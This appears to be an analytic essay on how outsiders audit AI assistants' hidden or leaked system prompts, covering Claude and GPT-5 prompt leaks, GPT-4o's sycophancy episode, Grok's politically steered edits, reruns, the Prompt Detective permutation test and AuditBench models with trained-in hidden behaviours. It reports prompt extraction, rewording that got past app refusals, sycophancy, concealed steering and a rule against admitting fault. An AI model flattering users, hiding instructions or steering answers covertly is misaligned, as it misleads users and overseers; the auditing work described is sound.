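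By September 2026 Anthropic had split the page into an index and one page per model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, says the page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and an update of 18 January 2026. If those are the only entries, the page omits the line Anthropic added on 19 November 2025, and an auditor checking an answer from December 2025 would find the wrong text there.

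The published prompts cover Claude's website and apps but not the API, Claude Code or Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). Willison's informal test of Claude Opus 4 is consistent with the API's exclusion. The published prompt includes the model's name, but when he asked the model through the API what it was, it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic.

Anthropic acknowledged a larger gap in late 2026. On 27 October, the index did not mention any unpublished versions. By 29 November, Anthropic's *System prompts* said that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with search on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic had launched its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. An auditor who tests a current Claude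 model with search on can therefore check a guess about its prompt only against a closely related published version.

### Claude 4, official and leaked

Anthropic published the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Within days Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user who collects extracted prompts, had what looked like a full copy. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares the two versions and shows that the leaked text began with the published material and then continued for much longer.

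| Part of the prompt | Official text | Leaked text |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, tone, safety, wellbeing, the 2024 US election | Yes | Yes |
| When and how to search the web | No | Yes, 6,471 tokens |
| Limits on quoting copyrighted text | No | Yes, repeated several times |
| How to build artifacts (small apps and documents shown beside the chat) | No | Yes |
| How to apply a writing style the user has picked | No | Yes |

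The part of the leak that matches the official text is weak evidence that the rest is real, because anyone could have pasted the official text above invented material. Support came later from the prompt Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It includes a worked example in the same unusual format as those in the leak, with a user's request, a sample response and a note headed "rationale".

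Even authentic instructions can be wrong about the product. According to the leaked text, artifacts could use only the software libraries it listed, but Willison knew of another that worked.

The copyright rules are the most relevant to an audit. Claude could include at most one quotation per answer, of fewer than 15 words, and no song lyrics. Another rule barred it from apologising for copyright infringement or admitting to it, even if a user accused it. That rule protects Anthropic more than the user, so it comes closer to steering than anything else Willison quotes from the leak. The official prompt did not include it.

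An auditor could have detected the 15-word limit from Claude's answers alone. Suppose, for illustration, that without the rule a fifth of Claude's quotations would be 15 words or longer. The chance that 50 independent quotations would all be shorter is then 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The ban on admitting infringement is much harder to detect, because few users would accuse Claude of infringement, and a refusal to admit fault could just as easily come from training.

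### Rules that appear and disappear

Changes in the published text can mislead an auditor about when a rule began. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a long new section against reproducing lyrics, and Willison doubted that its timing was a coincidence, because news had just broken that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He may be right about why the section was added, but the leaked Claude 4 instructions had banned lyrics more than 15 months earlier, at least for chats with search on. An auditor using only the published prompts would have dated the rule too late for those chats.

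The published prompt for Fable 5, released in June 2026, let Claude end an abusive conversation after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt left this out, which looked like a change of policy. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the feature, it described rules still in force, under which it would end a chat if the user asked and confirmed, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect persistent abuse and a clear warning. It said these rules came from a separate block of text outside the published core.

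Claude recited this account itself, so it isn't proof, but it agrees with a public Anthropic announcement that shows Claude ending a conversation at a user's request. If the account is accurate, Anthropic moved the rule out of the published text and rewrote it. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* found the same division for the previous model, whose memory, tool and artifact instructions appeared only in the extracted copy.

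### Reminders added during a conversation

Anthropic can also add text after a conversation has started. The Claude Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists six reminders that Claude may receive, including an "ip_reminder", an "ethics_reminder" and a "long_conversation_reminder", but does not include their wording. Anthropic sends some of them when a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, flags what the user has written. It adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions.

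Users knew about the long-conversation reminder well before that date. A post by Codependent AI, written in the voice of an AI companion, traces complaints to the summer of 2025 and describes text silently appended to users' messages. The post is a weak source on how the software works, but Anthropic's prompt confirms that the text is added to users' messages.

How users discovered the reminder is less clear. Fitzgerald complains in *The Long Conversation Problem* that Claude turned from a collaborator into a critic, and that users could watch the instruction arrive. Users could have noticed from the change in tone that something had happened, but they learned what the instruction was by reading it. The version that circulated repeated lines on wellbeing and flattery from the published Claude 4 prompt, so much of the reminder was not new to the model. Its position at the end of the latest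 message may have mattered more than its content.

There is less official documentation of the copyright notices that users have reported. "IP" presumably stands for intellectual property, and Mintlify's *Injection Attempts*, a page from a leak collection, lists the same six names as Anthropic. That confirms that such a reminder exists and that Anthropic had acknowledged it by April 2026 at the latest, but it doesn't confirm any of the wording that users attributed to it.

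*The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* describes a May 2026 conversation in which Claude's displayed reasoning mentioned an ethics reminder. When sent a screenshot, Claude seemed to admit that the reminder was real, then suggested that it had hallucinated the whole thing, which left the author unsure which was true. The reminder's name was in the system prompt that Anthropic had dated 16 April. However, the reasoning also mentioned an order to keep the reminder from users, which nothing Anthropic has published confirms.

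Reminders complicate testing in two ways. An audit made of single questions never gets long enough to trigger the long-conversation reminder, so it misses its effects. A test question about a sensitive topic may also set off a classifier and give Claude extra instructions, whose effect the auditor may mistake for the standing prompt's. Codex CLI is easier to study because its source code is public. Willison found the files containing the text it inserts at the end of a turn when a user has set a goal.

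### The hidden text in the GPT-5 API

Willison's date test on the GPT-5 API showed that OpenAI, too, adds text that it doesn't publish. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reprints the copy that Tommy Hughes extracted. In that copy, OpenAI also tells the model that it is running through an API and that software may have to process its output.

Willison searched GitHub for the odd phrase "desired oververbosity" and found that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT earlier, including with OpenAI's o3 model. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 invented the phrase for Hughes, though the older leak could have been in GPT-5's training data.

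The hidden prompt's low verbosity setting steers GPT-5 only mildly, and a developer can override it. But anyone who found GPT-5 briefer than a rival would probably have attributed this to its training. Willison asked OpenAI to document the prompt, and wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

### GPT-4o and the line about vibes

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Users noticed almost immediately that the model praised nearly anything they wrote. On Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Late that night the company edited the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model.

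Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the fix, and Pliny did. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, shows that OpenAI first told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe" and later told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". He introduced the old text as the prompt that caused the sycophancy. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says the prompt change "may have caused" it.

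The system message edit was the wrong explanation for GPT-4o's flattery, or at best an incomplete one, even though the edit was real, an employee had blamed it, and the leaked texts were apparently genuine. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, published on 29 April, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, attributed the problem to training. Models like GPT-4o learn partly from reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

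Willison added a correction to his post. OpenAI had confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

| Period | Model | Line about vibes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier GPT-4o | Present, by observers' reports | No comparable outcry |
| 25–27 April | Updated | Present | Very flattering |
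| From late on 27 April | Updated | Replaced | Less flattering, according to OpenAI |
| After the rollback | Earlier GPT-4o | Not known | More balanced, according to OpenAI |

Observers compared the new model's flattery before and after its prompt was edited, which measures how well the edit worked. To find out why the flattery began, they needed to compare the old model's flattery with the new model's before the edit, and the prompt may not have changed at all between those two. A copy of the prompt from early April would have exposed the mistake of using the first comparison to explain the flattery. The mistake is easy to make because people start collecting prompts after something has gone wrong, so the first change they catch is often the repair.

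The old line may still have made things worse, since an instruction to mirror users could do more harm in a model already inclined to please them. OpenAI did not report testing the updated model with only that line removed.

Users correctly reported that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed and in which direction, while OpenAI's tests before release had looked good and its trial users had liked the model. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but it launched the model anyway.

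It was also unclear which layer caused Claude to keep telling people to go to bed, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports several possible explanations. One AI researcher suggested a system prompt or a nearly full context window, and a bioengineering professor suggested phrases learned in training. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, which suggests training was the cause but doesn't confirm it. The article named xAI as a company that publishes its prompts but didn't mention that Anthropic's prompt was also available to check. The wellbeing section of the Opus 4.7 prompt asks for care for users' mental and physical health but doesn't mention sleep. This is evidence against an explicit instruction in the core prompt, but the unpublished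 parts may contain one, or Claude may have taken a general request for care too far.

### Reading biases off the page

Warwick Business School's *Caution* predicts behaviour from a prompt, whereas with GPT-4o people saw a behaviour and then looked for a prompt line to explain it. The paper uses a Claude prompt that leaked in May 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the current model, to derive seven biases that it expects to harm investment analysis. They include confirmation bias, anchoring on the user's first framing, too much weight on recent news and a false appearance of reasoning. The paper reports no test of Claude on any investment task. It calls the leak almost certainly authentic, partly because Claude, when shown the text, agreed that it was very similar to its own prompt.

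Some of the readings are plausible. For example, one line tells Claude to prioritise sources from the last one to three months for evolving topics, so an analyst who relied on Claude's searches could well see too little of a company's longer history.

Other claims depend on leaving out part of the text. The evidence for confirmation bias is one line telling Claude not to correct a person's terminology and another telling it not to explain its refusals. The second line has little to do with agreeing with users. The Claude 4 prompt that Anthropic published later that month tells Claude to check messages for false statements and to think carefully before accepting a user's correction. An article published by O'Reilly describes that prompt as nearly identical to its predecessor. Someone who quoted only the instructions about false statements and corrections could have predicted a contrarian assistant.

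The claim about simulated reasoning seems to be a misreading. Warwick Business School writes that Claude includes "rationale" blocks to explain its outputs to the user. In the Claude 4 leak, these blocks are notes Anthropic attached to sample answers to teach the model why each was good. Willison later tried one such example on Fable 5.1, asking for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, in almost the same words as the published sample. The reply Willison printed had no rationale block.

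The axolotl example shows that a prompt can sometimes predict an answer very closely, but two of Willison's other tests show that it can also predict very badly. Claude 3.7's prompt had told it to count letters one by one and to check classic puzzles for altered wording. Breunig (2025) interpreted such instructions as hot fixes, or short patches for known errors. Anthropic removed both from the Claude 4 prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4 still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. It failed an altered riddle about a surgeon, and still failed after Willison put the old puzzle instruction back into its prompt.

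Testing Warwick Business School's claims would take an experiment along these lines:

1. Write several hundred requests of the kind analysts send, each with one planted mistake, such as calling a company a recovery play when its accounts show steady decline.
2. Give them to the same model with the full leaked prompt, with the suspect line removed, and with no system prompt.
3. Have people who don't know which answer came from which version count how often Claude corrects the mistake.

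The difference in results between the first two versions is the effect of the line. Any bias that remains with no prompt comes from training or from the requests themselves. If removing the line raised the correction rate from 60% to 70%, the experiment would need about 350 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. To test anchoring, the experiment would use pairs of requests that label the same accounts once as a bargain and once as a trap, and would measure how far Claude's conclusion moved with the label. To test the claim about recent news, every version would need the same set of search results.

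The experiment would also have to use the same product that analysts use. When a fund runs Claude through the API, the model doesn't receive the app's prompt, so even a proven effect of that prompt might not appear in the fund's reports.

Warwick Business School suggests a counter-instruction for each bias, such as telling Claude to correct all inaccurate framing. Analysts could try these today, and they might well improve the answers. But an improvement wouldn't show that the system prompt had caused the problem. OpenAI's line against flattery likewise didn't show that the old prompt had caused GPT-4o's flattery.

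## Rerunning a model with its published prompt

In a rerun test, the tester changes only the prompt and asks the same model the same questions many times under each version. If the answers differ by more than the model's usual variation, the prompt caused the difference, at least for that model and those questions. The New York Times ran such a test on Grok's prompts in 2025, and two researchers at Columbia University have tried out a statistical version that could run automatically.

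### Why one answer is not enough

A model's word choice is partly random, so two answers to the same question can differ even under the same prompt. Suppose an assistant blames the political left for most violence in 40% of its answers under an old prompt and in 60% under a new one. A tester who asks once under each prompt will see either no difference or a difference in the wrong direction 64% of the time. The tester needs about 100 answers under each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

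If the tester scores each answer on a scale, say from left to right, the effect of the edit on a question *q* is

*d*(*q*) = average score under the new prompt − average score under the old prompt

It's best to keep *d*(*q*) separate for each question, because a prompt can move answers about taxes one way and answers about abortion the other, which would bring the overall average close to zero.

A further run with no prompt at all helps to locate the cause.

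| With the published prompt | With no prompt | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour appears | It doesn't | The text causes it in this model |
| The behaviour appears | It appears too | Training, or something else common to both runs, is enough |
| The behaviour doesn't appear | It doesn't either | The rerun lacks the cause, such as search results or unpublished text |
| The behaviour doesn't appear | It appears | The prompt suppresses it |

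If OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is right, the updated model would have flattered users with or without the line about vibes, as in the second row. Grok's praise of Hitler might belong in the third row, since xAI blamed instructions it had never published. A tester needs ablations like those xAI reported in July 2025 to find out which line of a prompt causes a behavior.

### The New York Times and Grok's dated prompts

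The New York Times published an analysis in September 2025 that used 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, reporters put the questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* says they asked the questions repeatedly, and the public radio station WUSF (2025) puts the total at thousands of answers.

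| Date | State of the published prompt | Example of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | First version on GitHub | Could not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | New line allowing "politically incorrect" claims | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July | xAI deletes that line late in the day | There are "potentially infinite" genders |
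| 11 July | New line against blindly trusting mainstream media | There are only two genders, and the other idea is "subjective fluff" |

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder writes instead that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which could be true even if the answers hadn't moved. FlowingData's version is probably the accurate one, because heise also describes a movement to the left.

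The count alone is weak evidence of an overall shift. At least 21 of the 41 questions moved right and about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 had moved at random, 21 or more would have moved right about 16% of the time. The split by subject and the order of events are harder to explain by chance. heise reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts, presumably the deletion of the line about politically incorrect claims, moved the answers sharply to the left and was reversed within days. Answers that move in opposite directions when a line is added and removed are good evidence that the line affects them.

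The edits told Grok to distrust the media, think independently and not avoid politically incorrect claims, but they didn't specify a political direction. The model may have interpreted this as an instruction to depart from whatever it treated as the mainstream view, which need not mean moving right on every subject. A guess in July that xAI had told Grok to be more conservative would have matched the effect on most of the questions but not the actual instruction.

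The answers to the question about violence also suggest how much a rerun can differ from the live product. In the rerun with the May prompt, Grok would not answer. But in June the bot on X told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", prompting Musk to complain that it was parroting legacy media. The user may have worded the question differently, xAI may have edited the prompt in between, or the bot may have found the claim through search. The June and July answers don't strictly contradict each other, since one side could commit more attacks and the other kill more people.

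The reporters also put the 41 questions to a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The rerun supports this conclusion as far as the wording is concerned, since xAI chose the wording and could have tested it. It is less convincing as evidence that xAI intended every effect of the wording, because xAI is unlikely to have wanted the shift to the left on abortion.

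Without a rerun, a before-and-after comparison on X is much harder to interpret. WUSF describes a user who asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his. Neither of the two lines xAI added to Grok's prompt in early July mentions fertility. They could still have led to the answer indirectly, or it could have come from a search for Musk's opinions or a change xAI never published.

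### What an API rerun leaves out

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period that the Times examined. If the reporters used one model for every date, they isolated the effect of the prompt but may not have reproduced what people on X saw on 11 July. If they changed models along with the prompts, the results mix two causes. The Decoder doesn't say which model they used.

Keeping a model fixed also depends on the company that runs it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that DeepSeek replaced the model behind the API name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. The paper scored nine AI companies on how well outsiders can follow changes after a release. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one in its safety documents. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points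 out of 37, and xAI scored 15. Six of the nine also restricted benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, in ways that could discourage this kind of testing.

The published text may be incomplete too. If a rerun of xAI's file from 8 July 2025 produced no praise of Hitler, that would rule out only the part of the prompt on GitHub as the cause.

Even the run with no prompt may contain hidden text. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 American elections. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Willison had found hidden text in OpenAI's API a year earlier. Such text matters more for claims about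 the model on its own, such as the Times' finding that Grok without its instructions was fairly neutral, than for comparisons of two prompts, where it is present in both runs.

Search can change the result even more than the prompt can. With search on, Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers. TechCrunch asked Parikh to repeat 30 of the races with search off, and Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other 3. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of the 30. Parikh suggested that GPT's preference came from the model, while Grok's depended largely on what it searched for and found. A rerun of Grok's prompt without its search tool could have missed nearly all of its preference for Republicans.

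The ChatGPT and Grok consumer apps both refused to recommend a candidate when asked the same direct question. OpenAI objected that the API did not reflect what ordinary users see. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that simple rewording got past the refusals, and that the recommendations then largely matched those from the API. In this case, an extra layer in the apps hid the models' preferences but did not remove them.

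### Prompt Detective

The Times' method requires someone to decide what counts as left or right. Levin and colleagues published a test in 2025, called Prompt Detective, that needs no such judgement. They designed it for companies that suspect a competitor of using their system prompt without permission. The test compares a service's answers with those of a model that runs the known prompt, and estimates whether the difference could be chance. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out the procedure:

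1. Choose *n* questions and collect *k* answers to each under both conditions.
2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, the same kind of tool that Zheng and colleagues used to compare extracted prompts.
3. Average the lists within each condition, which gives two average vectors, **m**₁ and **m**₂.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity *s* between **m**₁ and **m**₂. The lower it is, the more the two sets of answers differ.
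5. For each question, pool the 2*k* answers from both conditions, shuffle them and deal them into two new groups of *k*. Calculate the similarity *s*\* between the averages of the new groups.
6. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *s*\* is no higher than *s*.

If the prompt makes no difference, it doesn't matter which condition an answer came from, so the real similarity should look like a typical shuffled one. If the real similarity is lower than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. Kröger and Barkett count a p-value below 0.05 as a detection and a higher one only as insufficient evidence. They shuffle answers only within each question because answers about schools differ from answers about guns under any prompt, and that variation would obscure the prompt's effect if they shuffled across questions.

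An invented example is small enough to work through completely. Suppose a toy embedding gives each answer two numbers that add up to 1, and that the second number is higher the more the answer emphasises personal responsibility. There is one question, with four answers under each prompt:

| Condition | Second number in each answer | Average vector |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | (0.725, 0.275) |
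| New prompt | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | (0.375, 0.625) |

The cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.79. There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two groups of four, so the tester can try all of them. Only 4 give a similarity of 0.79 or lower: the real grouping, the same grouping with the 0.4 and the 0.5 exchanged, and each of these with the two groups swapped. The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, slightly above the threshold.

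Suppose a second question gives the same eight numbers. There are now 70 × 70 = 4,900 ways to group the answers, and 16 of them are at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value falls to 0.003. The shift is no larger than before, but it is much less likely to occur by chance on two questions than on one. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With more answers, there are also too many groupings to try them all, so the program samples groupings at random.

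### Detecting a simulated slant

Kröger and Barkett asked whether Prompt Detective could warn the public when a company begins to steer its assistant politically. They illustrate the problem with two answers about abortion. Under a neutral prompt, the model listed points of agreement and dispute. Under a prompt that gave it the role of a member of a conservative Christian community but told it never to mention its faith, it wrote about protecting "the most vulnerable" and supporting mothers and unborn children. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so a user who saw only the second might not suspect any steering.

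The main tests used pairs of short prompts, one neutral and one biased. In the religious set, the biased prompt assigned the model one of 20 worldviews, such as Catholic or Scientologist. In the political set, it made the model sympathetic to one of 20 controversies or conspiracy theories and told it to let this influence its answers without saying so. GPT-4o wrote five general questions for each set, and the political questions did not mention any of the theories. Some pairs were controls that used the same prompt twice.

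| Set | Model | Biased pairs detected | False alarms among controls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
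| Published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

Kröger and Barkett expected the conspiracy prompts to be harder to detect, but the test missed fewer of them. The prompts were "subtle" to a reader, but an embedding model picks up differences in style and emphasis that readers overlook. Across all the experiments, there were 5 false alarms in 196 controls, fewer than the roughly 10 expected at a 5% threshold.

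The last row comes closest to a real case. Kröger and Barkett took the prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 and wrote one variant with a conservative Christian slant. The test gave the right result in all 50 trials, but they used a single biased text, so the trials show that the test reliably detects this particular edit and give little evidence about others. There were also few controls, and 13 correct results out of 13 are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%.

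The edit was large. The variant has a new instruction to favour traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics", and additions to four existing instructions, including one to check media claims against "biblical values". xAI's real edits of early July 2025 consisted of two sentences, neither of which named an ideology. One of the five questions was about prayer in schools and religious symbols in courts, where a Christian slant would be most visible.

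Kröger and Barkett used xAI's own prompt from July 2025 as the neutral prompt, though it contains both of the lines that critics had blamed for Grok's turn to the right. Prompt Detective compares a new state with an old one, so it can't show whether the old one was neutral. If a company had steered its assistant from the first day, the test would detect nothing until the company stopped.

### From an alarm to an explanation

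A low p-value means that the answers changed. It does not show which topic the change concerns, except to the extent that the auditor's questions narrow it down, nor does it show the direction of the change or the instruction behind it. Prompt Detective therefore reaches only the first of the five levels in the travel-assistant example. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that it may flag trivial changes, since Levin and colleagues found that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. Kröger and Barkett suggest following an alarm with a second method that estimates political positions.

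False alarms also accumulate over repeated tests. An auditor who tested one topic every day at the 5% threshold would get about 18 false alarms a year from an assistant that never changed. Dividing the threshold by 365 would solve this, but each test would then need at least 7,300 shuffles to produce a p-value low enough to meet it.

The test also does not identify which layer of the service changed. In Kröger and Barkett's experiments, only the prompt could have changed, because they controlled everything else. On a live service, new training or a different search index could produce the same positive result. Other tests for changes in commercial models have the same limitation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats compression of the model, further training, an inserted prompt and outright replacement as one alternative hypothesis. *Token-Efficient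 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system prompt edits among the changes a service can undergo, but defines a change mathematically as a change in the model's parameters, which a prompt edit does not alter.

The rank-based test also uses questions that look like ordinary traffic, so that a company can't recognise the audit and send its questions to a different model. Five fixed questions about religion and politics, sent every day from one account, would be easy to recognise.

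Suspected changes to live services often go unexplained. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes the largest trial on such services, which checked 189 models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities that the models gave to words. It reports 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original. When asked about the changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

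### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

In one audit from September 2026, the behaviour is well documented but there is nothing to rerun. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held scripted conversations with six AI models in which the user first revealed a political identity and then asked, for example, whether abortion should be legal. The abortion scale ran from 0, for a complete ban, to 10, for no restrictions. In July 2026 Timoneda ran the script on Grok 4.3 and compared the results with conversations saved from Grok 3 in February.

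Grok 3 mostly avoided the question, but when pressed it agreed with the user. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7. An ordinary bias score would have missed most of this, because the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72 if refusals count as a neutral 5.

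The change is probably real, but the comparison has weaknesses that the main study doesn't. A single AI judge scored it, Timoneda did not register it in advance, and some averages come from very few answers, since Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice.

Timoneda writes that the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, "not why", and that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended it. The direction of the change fits xAI's public aims. Earlier in 2026 an xAI spokesperson described Grok 4.20 as "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. But such a general aim doesn't establish that anyone decided Grok should stop agreeing with liberals about abortion.

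The source of the behavior is slightly easier to narrow down than the intention behind it. Timoneda used the API and sent only the conversation, so the Grok app's prompt should not have affected the results. That leaves training, or text that xAI adds to API requests, as the cause. A rerun could have shown which it was if someone had a copy of that text for both versions, but Timoneda notes that Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

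Unlike this audit, the tests by the Times and by Kröger and Barkett used standard questions without a simulated political identity. When Timoneda asked Grok 4.3 about abortion without first revealing an identity, it declined to take a position 98% of the time. A rerun made up of single questions would have made the model seem cautious and missed its unequal treatment of users.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* draws a bolder conclusion from less evidence. It reports a Washington Post test in which Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's. The Decoder infers that someone deliberately intervened on certain topics. That may be correct, but the exception could also come from training data, and xAI's neglected repository had no current prompt to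 test.

### A blind test of xAI's real edits

The Times' reporters had the prompts in front of them, so they were measuring the effects of known text. Kröger and Barkett's program did not know which pairs were biased, but it only had to say whether something differed. Nobody appears to have published a study in which people who hadn't read xAI's edits tried to infer them from the answers. The dated record on GitHub makes one possible:

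1. An organiser takes successive versions of Grok's published prompt and pairs each with the one before it. Some pairs contain the same version twice.
2. The organiser runs one fixed model under both versions, with the same questions and conversations, and labels the two sets of answers A and B.
3. Auditors write down whether the sets differ, on which topics and in which direction, and what instruction would explain it.
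4. They then see five possible edits, one of them real, and choose the one that fits best.
5. Other people, who don't know who wrote which guess, score the written answers against the real edit.

Multiple-choice scores can be compared with chance. With 20 real edits, an auditor who guessed at random would pick 4 correctly on average, and would get 9 or more only about 1% of the time. The written guesses are a harder and more realistic test, because an auditor of a live product has no list to choose from. Many of xAI's edits were technical, and these would show how often auditors mistake technical edits for political ones.

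Auditors might already know some of the edits, because newspapers printed the July 2025 lines and an AI model used as an auditor may have read the whole repository in training. Less famous edits would therefore give fairer results. Because Grok 3 is no longer available, the organiser would also have to run the 2025 prompts on a later model, which might respond to them differently. The study would then measure whether people can infer real edits in general, rather than what users of X could have noticed at the time.

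For prompts still in use, an auditor could use Prompt Detective for something close to its original purpose, comparing the live bot with the same model running the published text. If xAI's published prompt were complete and both received the same search results, their answers should be indistinguishable. When the old instructions began to reach the bot on the night of 7 July 2025, the answers should have started to differ within hours, giving an auditor reason to suspect missing text four days before xAI described it.

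## Experiments in which the hidden instruction was planted

We know about Grok's South Africa replies and Gemini's images of the founding fathers only because someone noticed them, so the public cases can't show how many hidden instructions outsiders miss. If outsiders have correctly spotted 5 steering instructions, they could have missed none, or 90% if there were 50 in total. An experimenter who plants the behaviour knows the total, and can count false alarms by running the same tests on a model with nothing planted.

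The two most detailed experiments trained the behaviour into a model. Others used a system prompt instead, which is closer to what happened at xAI.

### Fifty-six models with something to find

*AuditBench* covers 14 hidden behaviours, each trained into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which makes 56 models. Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only on certain subjects, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor is also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each audit runs as follows:

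1. The auditing agent can write a system prompt for the model, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. In most runs it also has one extra tool.
2. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it has to narrow its findings to ten guesses.
3. Another AI model judges whether any of the ten captures the planted behaviour.
4. The researchers repeat the audit 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the agent had | Audits with a correct guess |
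|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that starts many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three helpers are black-box tools, and they did better than all five tools that look inside the model. Those five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on half of the 56 models. The honesty tool often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted effort on them.

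The "black-box" access here, however, is broader than an ordinary user's. Someone using ChatGPT or Grok in an app can't choose the first words of the model's answer or have it continue raw text. The closest comparison to an ordinary user is the 35.5% success rate for chat alone, and even that agent could write its own system prompts.

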